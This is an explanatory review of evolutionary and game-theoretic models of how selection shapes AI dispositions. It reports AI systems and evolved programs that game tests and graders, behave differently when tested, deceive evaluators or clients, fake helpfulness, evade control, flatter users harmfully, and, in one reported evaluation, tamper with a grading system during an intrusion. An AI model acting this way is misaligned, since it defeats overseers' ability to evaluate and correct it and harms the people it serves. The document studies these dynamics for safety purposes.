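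The fine needed to deter unsafe development depends on when regulation starts. In the short race in the table, a fine of 10 points per round would stop an unsafe developer from gaining ground among safe ones. Once every developer is unsafe, the fine would have to reach about 29 points per round before a developer gained by becoming safe. Better detection would barely help: even if customers always noticed unsafe work, an unsafe developer's gain against a safe one would fall only from 60.5 to 60.0, because a developer that is caught loses a round's sales but can still win the prize. A regulator that could keep unsafe developers from collecting the prize would have far more influence.

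For long races with a low risk, the model implies the opposite policy, which is to encourage developers to take more risks. This is hard to accept because the model counts only the developers' payoffs and assumes that a disaster ruins no one except the unsafe developer. Counting harm to the public would make safety desirable at lower levels of risk, but no more profitable for developers. The model also leaves out developers who would take precautions as long as their rivals did.

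Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated developers who compete only with their neighbours in a network. Placing the developers on a grid, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, changed almost nothing. Unsafe development became much less common in networks where a few developers had many connections and most had few. Regulation was still necessary for some short races, but Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could focus on a few influential developers. The simulations had 100 to 1,024 developers, so the result may apply better to the many companies that build on AI models than to the few that train the most advanced ones.

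### Could people and AI become one evolutionary individual?

Selection between groups can eventually turn a group into an individual. Animal cells descend from cells that lived alone, and mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria. Biologists call this an evolutionary transition in individuality. The parts largely stop reproducing on their own, and selection acts on the whole.

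Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that people and AI devices could go through such a transition, and that outside rules could start it. Rainey illustrates this with an experiment on mixtures of red and green bacteria in 60 small wells. Every two days, the experimenters discarded half of the mixtures and used each survivor to start two new ones. When they chose survivors at random, the faster-growing green cells had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the mixtures closest to an equal balance of red and green, both colours persisted. The bacteria had no way of reproducing as a mixture until the experimenters' routine provided one.

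A law could do the same for people and AI by requiring everyone to carry an AI device and parents to copy its contents onto their children's devices. Each person and their device would then form a pair that differed from other pairs, resembled the parents' pair and might affect how many children the person had. Selection could act on these pairs even if no AI system copied itself. Rainey expects this to make people increasingly dependent on their devices, and worries that a government or religious group could use the inherited software to control behaviour.

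Rainey and Michael Hochberg developed the idea in a 2025 article in PNAS. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they describe a possible future in which people would provide reproduction and energy while AI handled information. They see early signs of this in AI's influence on people's choice of partner, careers and education.

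However, dependence alone would not be enough to make humans and AI a new individual. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) distinguishes three cases. A central AI system that never reproduces could change which people have more children, but it would not form a new individual with them. AI lineages that reproduce could become partners of human lineages, much as some bacteria live permanently inside insects. Or children could inherit AI systems from their parents, as in the 2023 proposal.

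Companies might offer a faster route. They compete and grow, but they don't normally reproduce. If an AI system contained a company's routines, knowledge and training methods, someone could copy it, hire new staff and start a second company much like the first. Competition would then favour the combinations of AI and business that produced the most successful descendants. These companies might keep the employees who best followed the AI system's instructions.

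That difference is central to the strongest objection to treating groups of people as evolutionary individuals. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, argues that human societies mostly spread or persist and seldom produce daughter societies. Growth lets one society replace another, but it is much worse than repeated reproduction at building complex adaptations. Nejad Kourki doesn't discuss AI. Copyable companies would escape the objection if they produced many similar descendants, which today's companies don't do.

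A human generation lasts decades, while developers replace AI models within months or a few years. A child who inherits a parent's device might get its records and settings, but the model that used them would have been replaced long before. If most people also use the same few models, their devices will differ mainly in stored data, which leaves less variation for selection to act on. Rainey's law would have to preserve the parts of a device that affect how people live.

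Another objection is that people have always depended on tools, yet nobody thinks a carpenter and a hammer form a new individual. Rainey replies that AI can learn from its user and respond, so the two could adapt to each other much faster. This is a good reason to expect people to become more dependent on AI, but mutual adaptation would not by itself provide inheritance.

A shared evolutionary fate does not imply a shared mind either. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) separates the two questions and describes five levels of mental integration, from using AI as an external tool to maintaining memories and ideas jointly with it. Shi considers the highest level unproven. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) likewise stresses that Rainey's latest article sets out conditions for a transition but does not predict one.

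If a transition did happen, people would not necessarily be in charge. The ancestor of mitochondria lost most of its genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus, and Rainey warns that people could end up in a similar position even though they created AI. Hochberg calls such a transformation "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because past transitions produced more complex and stable forms of life. But the stability of the whole is little evidence that its parts fare well. Nejad Kourki mentions evidence that some early cities were complex without strong central control, so a loss of freedom may not be inevitable, although those cities had not become individuals in the evolutionary sense.

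## Arguments about which dispositions selection favours

Even if AI systems do evolve, Lewontin's conditions don't determine which dispositions will spread. Hendrycks argues that selfish ones will. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Competition between companies and between states will decide which AI systems spread.
2. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
3. The mechanisms that made people altruistic towards one another would not make AI systems altruistic towards people.
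4. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish.

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads the actor's own information, often at the expense of others, whatever the motive. A male lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense because their mother can then mate with him sooner, even though he isn't trying to spread his genes. An AI system that takes over someone's job often counts as selfish too, even if it has no goals of its own.

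### Does competition reward fewer scruples?

Hendrycks expects companies to give AI agents broad goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, along with limits on what they may do. One company might forbid its agent to break the law, while another might only tell it not to get caught. The agent with the looser limit has more options, so Hendrycks expects it to do better and to spread. He also expects people to check their agents less as months pass without errors, because companies that keep checking will fall behind.

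Having more options is an advantage only if using them doesn't backfire. Suppose an agent that breaks the law leaves 5% more copies each year, but loses all of them if it is caught. With a 2% chance of being caught, it leaves 2.9% more copies on average than a law-abiding agent, but with a 10% chance it leaves 5.5% fewer. Competition therefore favours lawbreaking where detection is poor or penalties are light, and both conditions depend on courts, regulators and customers.

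Hendrycks argues from history that competition has already eroded safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself by playing millions of games and became much stronger, but its decisions are harder to explain. The example shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that they will accept systems that work against them, since AlphaZero is no more selfish than Deep Blue.

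### Is selfishness just another word for fitness?

Hendrycks defines selfishness so broadly that the second premise is almost true by definition, because selection favours whatever spreads. An AI tutor that people copy because it teaches well also spreads its own information, so it counts as selfish even though it is harmless. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, describes selfish traits more narrowly as those that expand AI systems' influence at people's expense. The narrower definition makes the conclusion alarming, but the premise then needs evidence that harmful systems leave more copies than harmless ones.

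Hendrycks names four traits that could help an AI system spread: being useful, merely appearing useful, preserving itself and seeking power. The case for self-preservation is fairly strong, and it holds even if the system has no desire to survive. If a company can easily switch off one system but has built its daily operations around another, it will probably keep the second, even if the two work equally well. Seeking power could help because an agent with more money and influence can do more for its owner. But an owner might see such an agent as a rival or a liability, so this advantage depends on the owner's trust.

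### Would people have anything to offer?

Hendrycks argues that the mechanisms that support altruism would not lead AI systems to be altruistic towards people. Reciprocity works only while each side can benefit the other. People cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, and far more capable AI systems might have as little reason to cooperate with people. Group selection would favour groups made up only of AI systems once people added nothing to a group's success. It can also make groups vicious towards outsiders, as chimpanzee troops are. Kin selection gives AI systems no reason to help people, because the two are unrelated.

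More intelligent AI systems might become more moral, but Hendrycks points out that relying on this means assuming that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for people, and that AI systems will act on them. For instance, a system that set out to maximize total pleasure might conclude that it should replace people with digital minds that need less space and energy.

These arguments are convincing if people have nothing to offer AI systems, but much weaker while people control computing power, electricity and money. Hendrycks considers three other mechanisms more promising: incentives, artificial consciences, and institutions in which cooperators band together against exploiters. The conclusion that influential AI systems will be selfish therefore depends on all three failing.

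### The case for obedient flatterers

In the April 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that Hendrycks offered only verbal arguments, although biology and economics have many formal models. Cowen asked for a model in which people copy and recommend AI systems that please them, and most people don't want a ruthless assistant. In this model, people could also use contracts to reward AI systems for good work, as employers do, and stop investing in systems that shirk.

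Cowen was right that the argument needed a better account of human choice, but a system can please people without serving their interests. Hendrycks had already warned that if people reward answers they believe to be true, AI systems may learn to confirm people's mistaken beliefs. Contracts have a similar weakness, since they work only if the buyer can tell whether the system did the job.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, predicts the opposite of what Hendrycks predicts. Organisms evolved drives for survival and dominance because they had to compete for resources, whereas technologies spread because they are useful, and training on human feedback strengthens whatever users like. Heylighen concludes that selection makes AI systems submissive or sycophantic, "the opposite of selfish". The danger is then that chatbots agree with people whose beliefs are unrealistic or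 whose emotions are unhealthy. Heylighen cites cases in which chatbots encouraged users who later developed psychosis or killed themselves.

Hendrycks's and Heylighen's predictions conflict less than they seem to. Hendrycks's definition of selfishness doesn't require a selfish motive, so it includes a chatbot that spreads by flattering people and harms them in the process. Heylighen's argument is a good reason to doubt that selection for usefulness would directly produce a wish to dominate. But a system that submits to its user can still harm other people, for example by helping the user commit fraud.

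AI agents can also do harm while pursuing a task someone gave them. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation in which roughly 1,200 agents worked on cybersecurity tasks and about 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. An independent investigation found that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Nobody has established how they acquired this behaviour, but a strong tendency to pursue a high score could explain it even if the agents had no drive to survive.

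### AI systems that design their successors

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Kenneth Harris models a future in which AI programs design their own successors and people decide how much computing power to give each program's descendants. That allocation is the program's fitness. If a program has 100 copies and a fitness of 3, it leaves 300 successors. If each successor has a 20% chance of having a particular design, 60 of them will have it.

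Harris treats evolution as movement along a tree that keeps branching and never returns to an earlier program, because successors may differ radically from their parents and the number of possible programs is practically endless. The number of programs that would fit in one terabyte has more than two trillion digits.

A program's long-run success depends on its descendants' fitness as well as its own. Suppose program A has a fitness of 4 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A has four times as many successors as B. After three generations the two lines are equal in size, and after four, B's line is twice as large.

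The lineage exponent measures this long-run growth. If one copy of a program has Z(s) descendants after s generations, its lineage exponent is

g = lim Z(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

The lineage exponent is the geometric mean, over all generations, of the average fitness in the lineage. It is 1 for A and 2 for B. A descendant can never have a higher lineage exponent than its ancestor, because its descendants are also the ancestor's descendants.

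Harris illustrates this with a binary tree. The original program has a fitness of 1, and each program is equally likely to design a better or a worse successor. The first redesign changes fitness by 1/2, the next by 1/4, the next by 1/8, and so on. After two redesigns there are four types:

| First and second redesign | Fitness | Share of population | Lineage exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Better, better** | 1.75 | 37.5% | 2 |
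| **Better, worse** | 1.25 | 37.5% | 1.5 |
| **Worse, better** | 0.75 | 12.5% | 1 |
| **Worse, worse** | 0.25 | 12.5% | 0.5 |

In this tree, a program's lineage exponent equals the upper limit that its descendants' fitness can approach. The program with a fitness of 1.25 is fitter than the original and already common, but its descendants can never exceed 1.5, so its share of the population eventually falls to zero. The only line that lasts is the one in which every redesign was an improvement, and its fitness approaches 2 without reaching it.

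### When fitness rises, and what rises with it

Fitness rises in the binary tree because every program has some chance of designing a better one, but it doesn't rise in every version of the model. If each program designs only one successor, and each successor is half as fit as its parent, average fitness falls towards zero. People decide which programs get computing power, but they can't give it to a better design that no program has produced. Harris notes that an intelligent system might design a worse successor because a temporary decline could be a necessary step towards long-term success.

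A condition called η-locking rules out such a decline. It requires every program to have at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy that has the same fitness and produces only copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest value that any line of designs can reach or approach.

To see why, suppose this highest value is 2 and η is 10%. Even the fittest program puts at least 10% of its successors into a locked line, so the unlocked population can grow by a factor of at most 1.8 per generation. A locked line with a fitness of 1.9 grows by a factor of 1.9, so it overtakes the unlocked programs, and one with a fitness of 1.95 would overtake it in turn. Eventually, almost the whole population consists of locked copies with a fitness close to 2.

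Under a weaker condition, in which every program has at least a fixed chance of producing a successor as fit as itself, average fitness can still fluctuate forever. If that chance is 10%, the long-run geometric mean of average fitness is at least a tenth of the highest reachable value.

Developers could approximate locking by keeping each version of a model available alongside its successors. But the theorem also requires the old version to keep its fitness, and an old model may become less useful as people's tasks change.

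The upper limit on fitness matters because failures can remain common without one. Suppose a new program is so fit that its successors outnumber all earlier programs combined. Of these, 10% are locked copies, 1% are an even fitter design, and 89% are useless. If the fitter design repeats the pattern on a larger scale, nearly 89% of the population can be useless in each generation, even though average fitness grows without limit. This would be dangerous if a failed program could cause a catastrophe.

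High fitness isn't necessarily good for people. If a program's expected value to people depends continuously on its fitness, the average value approaches the expected value at maximum fitness, which may be good or bad. In Harris's example of a bad outcome, a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving its evaluators. If programs inherit and redesign the two traits independently, and fitness has an upper limit and satisfies the locking condition, both parts rise to their maximum.

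Suppose capability can add up to 8 to a program's fitness and deception up to 2. A fully capable but honest program has a fitness of 8, while an equally capable deceiver has 10. If the two start out equally common, deceivers outnumber honest programs by more than nine to one after ten generations. Making evaluators better at recognizing capability doesn't stop deceivers from spreading as long as deception still adds to fitness.

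The result holds only if deception raises fitness and does not interfere with capability. If evaluators catch deceivers often enough that deception lowers fitness, selection removes it. Harris suggests replacing human judgment with objective tests, which would remove the advantage of deceiving human evaluators but not the advantage of exploiting flaws in the tests. This seems right, but many qualities people want from AI systems, such as the ability to give good advice, have no objective test.

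In the model, people choose which programs to run, which is one of the things Cowen asked for. But each program has a fixed fitness that doesn't depend on what other programs do, so the model can't represent cooperation or spite. It also leaves out merging, communication between programs, and people who change their behaviour in response to what AI systems do.

### When people respond to what AI systems do

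*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) adds human responses. In its model, an AI instance either spends a fraction c of its resources on helping people or spends everything on making more copies. In each generation, with probability p, a failure such as a fault in shared weights hits every instance in a lineage. People then repair each helpful instance with probability s and each unhelpful one with probability 1 − s.

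If people repair helpful and unhelpful instances equally often, selection never favours helping, however much AI systems depend on people. Helpful instances may make people richer and better able to repair AI systems, but every lineage benefits, including those that give no help. This supports Hendrycks's view that mutual benefit is not enough to protect people.

If people repair only helpful instances and AI systems can't repair themselves, a lineage with no helpful instances disappears at the first failure. The fastest-growing lineage has a share p/c of its instances helping, up to 100%, where p is the chance of a failure in each period and c is the fraction by which helping reduces an instance's growth. With p = 2% and c = 10%, that share is 20%. It drops to about 8% if s, the accuracy with which people target repairs, falls to 90%, and to zero if s falls below about 85%. Even with perfect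 targeting, selection stops favouring help once AI systems can repair themselves about a fifth as well as people can.

People can do better by also rewarding helpful instances between failures. If the reward is a fraction B of an instance's normal resources, and people give it with the same accuracy, selection favours helping all the time when

(2s − 1)B ≥ c

This resembles Hamilton's rule, with 2s − 1 in the place of relatedness. If helping costs 10% and the reward is 20%, people must identify which systems help them with at least 75% accuracy. Cowen's intuition is therefore correct under some conditions, since people can give helpful systems an advantage if they can identify them accurately enough.

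The mixed result, in which 20% of instances help, assumes that instances of one lineage choose independently. If they all made the same choice in each generation, as copies of one model might, selection would generally favour lineages that always help or lineages that never do. These calculations also take people's response as given. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that quantities such as p and s are hard to estimate.

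Punishing unhelpful systems too severely can favour systems that fake helpfulness. In one example, helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, faking helpfulness reduces it by 15%, escaping human control reduces it by 20%, and inspectors misjudge one system in ten. If people cut the growth of systems they judge unhelpful by 10%, selection still favours openly unhelpful systems. A 30% cut favours systems that really help. A 90% cut favours fakers, because honest systems lose too much growth when inspectors misjudge them.

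The effects of control may not last either. Suppose people stop enforcing penalties and treat all systems alike, and helping reduces a system's fitness by 5%. If failures are rare and AI systems go through 50 generations in one human generation, the ratio of helpers to non-helpers falls by about 92% in that time.

Brennan and colleagues find a similar dependence on the environment. They consider a lineage whose copies all face the same choice between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. Only copies that make the rewarded choice reproduce, and the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations. A copy that always does the task has the best chance of reproducing, but a lineage of such copies dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule. The lineage that grows fastest has 80% of its copies doing the task and 20% following the rule. If a developer selects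 agents in a test environment that rewards only the task, copies that follow the rule only slow their lineage's growth, and the lineage that survives may fail in the outside world.

None of these models supports a general tendency towards selfishness or obedience. The table combines their results with those for games between AI agents:

| Disposition | Conditions that favour it | Who sets the conditions |
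|---|---|---|
| **Usefulness** | Those who choose systems can tell good work from bad | Customers and developers |
| **Sycophancy** | Users' approval counts for more than their long-term interests | Developers who train on ratings, and users |
| **Deception** | Appearing capable adds to fitness, and evaluators rarely catch deceivers | Evaluators, buyers and regulators |
| **Reciprocity** | Agents meet repeatedly or know one another's reputations, and errors are rare | Operators of the platforms where agents meet |
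| **Helping copies of the same model** | Each team runs one model, and team results decide which models spread | Companies that assemble and buy teams |
| **Harming rivals** | Relative success counts, competitors are few, and retaliation is unlikely | Buyers, contest organizers and regulators |
| **Helping people at a cost** | People accurately reward or repair helpful systems, which can't easily manage without them | Users and owners of computing power, and developers who decide how independent systems become |
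| **Evading control** | Penalties are harsh, inspectors make mistakes, and evasion is cheap | Developers and regulators |
| **Gaining influence at people's expense** | The people harmed have no say in which systems spread, or people no longer decide | Companies and states in competition, with no single party in charge |

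## Experiments with evolving programs and self-improving agents

In a mathematical model, researchers have to assume which traits help an AI system spread. Since about 1990, they have also let small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete, and observed which ones became common. These programs are far simpler than any AI model, but some do leave more copies than others.

### Parasites in Tierra

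The biologist Thomas Ray ran the first successful experiments of this kind in 1990 with a system called Tierra. Its "creatures" were short programs that copied themselves into free memory, sometimes with errors. Tierra deleted the oldest programs and those that made the most mistakes. Ray set no task, and *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) explains that the only selection pressure was for fast copying, which favoured shorter programs. Ray's original program had 80 instructions. The University of Delaware's *Messenger* reported in 1992 that the smallest descendant had 22 and copied itself almost six times as fast.

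Some programs in Tierra became shorter by losing their copying code. Tierra let programs run instructions stored in a neighbour's memory, so these "parasites" copied themselves by running a neighbour's copying code. A population of only parasites could not reproduce, so parasites, like Hawks in the Hawk-Dove game, reproduce less successfully as they become more common.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes what evolved in Ray's Tierra after the first parasites. Some hosts became immune, and new parasites got around the immunity. "Hyper-parasites" captured parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves. Groups of identical programs evolved that ran parts of one another's code, and then cheaters evolved that exploited those groups. Ray had expected to spend years adjusting Tierra before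 anything interesting happened, but all this began the first time it ran without crashing.

Exploitation can therefore evolve even if nobody rewards it and no program has a goal. But here it depended on Ray's choice to let programs run, but not overwrite, one another's code. The closest equivalent among AI agents would be an agent that ran on another agent's computing budget, and the platform's operator can decide whether that is possible.

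### Complex functions and robust copiers in Avida

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown created a similar system, Avida, in 1993. It gives extra processor time to programs that perform tasks, so they copy themselves faster. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues rewarded programs for performing nine logical functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings of 32 binary digits and marks the positions where they match. The original program could perform none of the nine, but EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations.

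In one population that the experimenters examined closely, EQU appeared at the 111th change in its line of descent. Of those changes, 45 raised fitness, 48 had no effect and 18 lowered it. The change just before EQU destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. Reversing that change eliminated EQU, so the harmful mutation had been necessary.

The experimenters made this progress possible by setting larger rewards for harder functions. The rewards multiplied, so a program that performed all nine functions received about 34 million times as much energy as one that performed none. Complex functions evolved by building on simpler ones that were also rewarded. Avida therefore shows that selection can produce complex abilities when the intermediate steps are rewarded, but not that an open environment such as the internet would reward them.

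A program that copies itself quickly can lose to a slower one when mutations are frequent. In 2001, Claus Wilke and colleagues evolved 40 pairs of Avida populations, each pair from one ancestor. One population in each pair mutated four times as often as the other. In 12 pairs, the population with fewer mutations produced a program that copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The experimenters then made the two programs compete at various mutation rates. In all 12 pairs, the slower program outcompeted the faster one once the mutation rate was high enough.

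When mutations are frequent, a program that copies itself slowly can outcompete a faster one if more of its mutated copies still work. Suppose a fast program makes three copies per generation and a slow one makes two. Any mutation ruins a copy of the fast program, but half of the slow program's mutated copies work as well as the original. If 10% of copies mutate, the fast program leaves 2.7 working copies on average and the slow one leaves 1.9. If 60% mutate, the fast program leaves 1.2 and the slow one leaves 1.4.

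Wilke and colleagues named this effect "survival of the flattest". *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* argues that "flattest" is not the opposite of "fittest", because resistance to mutation is part of fitness.

*Evolved digital ecosystems* (2013) acknowledges that some people doubt whether digital experiments apply to living species, but in this case the virus experiments mentioned earlier support the same conclusion.

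AI models change through fine-tuning, compression and merging rather than through copying errors. A trait that survives these changes, whether harmful or safe, could outlast a more useful one that doesn't. A developer who wants a safe disposition to persist in a lineage therefore has to make it hard to remove, as well as put it into the first model.

### Programs that behaved differently when tested

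Ofria once wanted to study resistance to mutation in Avida without letting the programs become faster. After each mutation, Avida paused, ran the mutant in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while but later rose.

Lehman and colleagues report that the test always supplied the same input numbers, and programs had evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received those numbers. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment, but copying speeds kept rising because programs had evolved that performed the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. A program that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could use the task to copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each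 lineage and removing any running program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

These programs were unaware that they were being tested. Programs can therefore evolve to behave well only during tests without intelligence or intention, as long as new variants keep appearing and the test keeps removing those that fail.

But the test alone would not have made such programs common. Suppose 30% of a developer's candidate models misbehave openly, and 0.1% misbehave only outside the test. Discarding the first group raises the share of the second only from 0.1% to 0.14%. In Avida, the hidden type spread because, after passing the test, it copied itself faster than the rest. The comparable danger for AI models is greatest when the behaviour a test is meant to remove also attracts more users after release.

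Two other cases in the collection involve cheating and deception. In one, an automatic repair system scored programs by comparing their output with files of correct answers. An evolved program deleted the files, which gave it and all its competitors perfect scores. In the other, robots searching for food and avoiding poison could signal with a blue light. Under conditions that should favour altruism, they evolved to signal where the food was. But when some robots had adapted to treat blue as a sign of food, competing robots evolved to show blue at the poison.

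Lehman and colleagues selected 32 anecdotes of surprising results from 90 submissions. They point out that researchers usually leave such surprises out of their papers, so the ordinary literature makes evolution seem to follow researchers' intentions more closely than it does. The collection has the opposite bias, because researchers had no reason to submit experiments in which a test worked as planned. The anecdotes are good evidence that selection can favor solutions that pass a test without doing what researchers intended, but they can't show how often this happens.

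### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray and the creators of Avida wrote their first self-copying programs by hand. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues instead started with 131,072 random strings of 64 characters. In each round, a computer joined the strings in random pairs, ran each pair as one program and then separated them. A string could overwrite itself and its partner, and there were no tasks or scores. Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs.

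Self-copying programs took over about as often when Agüera y Arcas and colleagues turned off random mutation, so the researchers concluded that such programs arise mostly through interaction. But they could detect self-copying programs only after a takeover. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), by a team that included some of the same researchers, introduced a way to recognize them individually. Interacting programs produced the first one after an average of 5 million candidates. Searching through completely random strings took 29 million, but searching through random strings in which about half the characters were valid instructions took only 450,000. Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find self-copying programs, although they need it to spread.

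Most self-copying programs also die out early, as most mutants with an advantage do in the Moran process. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues added one working self-copier to a random population, it took over within 128 rounds only 22% of the time. No self-copiers arose by themselves in the programming language SUBLEQ, where the shortest one they could write was 60 characters long. None arose even in a modified version of the language where a self-copier needed only 25 characters.

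An AI agent that copied itself would have to move billions of weights and find computing power to run them. This is far too complex to arise by chance from random code, so these experiments provide little evidence about how likely self-copying agents are. If such agents appear, people or other AI systems will probably have built them.

### Copying and problem-solving together

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added tasks to this kind of experiment. They divided 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes among 32 areas, each with its own polynomial to calculate. A program that gave correct answers for three inputs had up to a 100% chance of interacting with another program in that round, compared with 30% for one that failed. A program that passed still needed code that would copy it. Both abilities evolved, often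 in the same programs.

The earliest self-copying programs needed all 32 of their bytes for copying, so the number of solved tasks fell as these programs spread. More compact programs then replaced them and had room for problem-solving code. The compact programs also withstood mutation better and took over even when there were no tasks to solve, but did so sooner when there were.

Some of these programs, too, behaved differently when tested. The experimenters had reduced the reward for programs that took many steps to answer. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to stop early only in the test, by checking a value that was almost always above zero there and always zero during interactions. The programs still gave correct answers, so this did no harm, but it shows how easily selection can exploit a difference between a test and ordinary operation.

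In a further experiment, the system did the copying itself, so programs could use all their memory for calculation. These populations solved more of the harder tasks. If this also holds for more useful programs, developers who want good problem-solvers gain nothing by letting programs control their own reproduction.

### Language-model agents that revise their own strategies

Mutations in these systems are random, but a language model can consider why it lost and write a better strategy. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of such revision in 50 bidding contests. In one, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days, and the other needs at least $6,500, so neither can honestly promise to meet both conditions. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders write. A second copy of GPT-4o compares their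 claims with the facts.

After one session, a bidder reflected on the result and rewrote its instructions once. Its weights did not change. The table shows the results for six models, all now old, when the prompt neither allowed nor forbade deception:

| Model | Contests won, before → after | Sessions with a false claim | False claims per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-Max-Preview** | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 3.6 → 3.7 |
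| **DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp** | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 3.0 → 3.4 |
| **Kimi K2** | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 3.5 → 3.8 |
| **GPT-5** | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 3.5 → 3.9 |
| **Grok 4** | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 3.3 → 3.6 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 3.1 → 3.5 |

Ying and colleagues conclude that competition gradually makes agents more deceptive. But the models were already making false claims in most sessions. On average, the number of false claims rose by only a tenth, while wins rose more than sixfold, so the additional false claims can't by themselves explain the additional wins.

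The "before" win rates are also puzzling. They match the results of contests in which each bidder submitted a single proposal, where the two bidders' win rates add up to at most 16% even though the client was instructed to name a winner. In contests where bidders debated each other, the two rates add up to 100% even without any revision. If the "after" figures come from debates, the change of format could account for much of the improvement.

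Ying and colleagues also report that the share of turns containing a lie rose, for example from 52% to 68% for Qwen. This rise is hard to interpret. With one proposal per session, the share should equal the share of sessions with a false claim, but that was 88% for Qwen before the revision, not 52%.

In further trials, three of the models received advice for the revision, using ten of the contests and a prompt that allowed deception. Some agents were advised to deceive and others to avoid lying. Kimi won 90% of contests after advice to deceive, and Gemini won all of them after advice to avoid lying. Strategies developed with advice to deceive also worked better in new contests, where Qwen won every time, compared with 67% after advice to be honest. But Gemini and Kimi still made more than five false claims per session when advised to be honest, compared with about 3.7 for agents without guidance.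 The trials therefore compare two kinds of advice and can't show how well honesty works.

This experiment also doesn't test selection, because each agent revised itself once and had exactly one successor. In the Price equation, the whole change therefore belongs to the transmission term. Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but they didn't test whether honest or deceptive bidders could invade a population of the other type. To study selection, they would have to copy the instructions of winning agents more often than those of losing agents and track the shares of honest and deceptive agents over several generations.

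Deception might well spread in that experiment, because the client can't check any claim and bidders have no reputation to lose. Deception wins under similar conditions in Harris's model. Checking claims could change the result. Suppose a deceiver wins 70% of contests against honest bidders, while two honest bidders are equally likely to win against each other. If the client checks the winner's claims and switches to the rival whenever it finds a lie, deceivers lose their advantage while they are rare, provided the client catches more than 29% of those who win.

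Deliberate revision changes the speed of the process more than its direction. Avida's programs needed a long series of mutations to get around Ofria's test, whereas a language model can write a deceptive strategy after losing one contract, without a population of rivals. Unlike random mutation, a model can also follow advice, but the "honest" bidders still made false claims, which suggests that advice may have little effect when lies still win contracts.

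## Selection environments that favour cooperation and safety

Telling agents to be honest may achieve little if lying wins them contracts, but developers, customers and regulators can change which behaviour is rewarded. One simple change is to add committed cooperators, agents that cooperate whatever the others do and stay in the population even if they earn too little.

### When committed cooperators help

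In the donation game, committed cooperators don't make cooperation the higher-scoring strategy, because they help defectors as much as cooperators. If donating takes 1 point from the donor (c = 1), defecting still scores 1 point more than cooperating, whether 1% or 90% of the population is committed.

Committed cooperators can have a much larger effect in a stag hunt. Two agents that hunt together get 4 points each. An agent that hunts alone gets 1, and an agent that waits for a partner who has gone off alone gets 0. If a share p of the others will hunt together, joining them earns 4p on average, which is better than 1 once p exceeds 1/4. When everyone hunts alone, no agent gains by switching on its own, but a committed share just above 1/4 makes joining the better choice for everyone else. Once the others have switched, the committed agents are no longer needed. A scheme for sharing reports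 of faulty AI agents might work the same way if reporting is worthwhile only when enough others do it.

Committed cooperators can also spread cooperation because others copy them. Masuda (2012), in *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*, lets ordinary players copy anyone, including the zealots, with chances proportional to fitness. The zealots never switch, so there is always some cooperation to copy. Mutual cooperation earns 1, a defector earns T against a cooperator, and the other two payoffs are 0. All ordinary players end up cooperating if

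T ≤ 1 + y/w

where y is the number of zealots per ordinary player and w is the intensity of selection. With T = 1.5 and w = 0.1, one zealot for every 20 ordinary players is enough. With w = 1, the same number of zealots gets only 10% of ordinary players to cooperate. Zealots that are committed only 90% of the time do almost as well.

The effect depends on players often copying someone less successful than themselves. A firm that always copied its highest-earning agent would benefit little from the effect, and would have to keep paying for agents that its replacement rule would otherwise remove.

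### People and AI agents in one population

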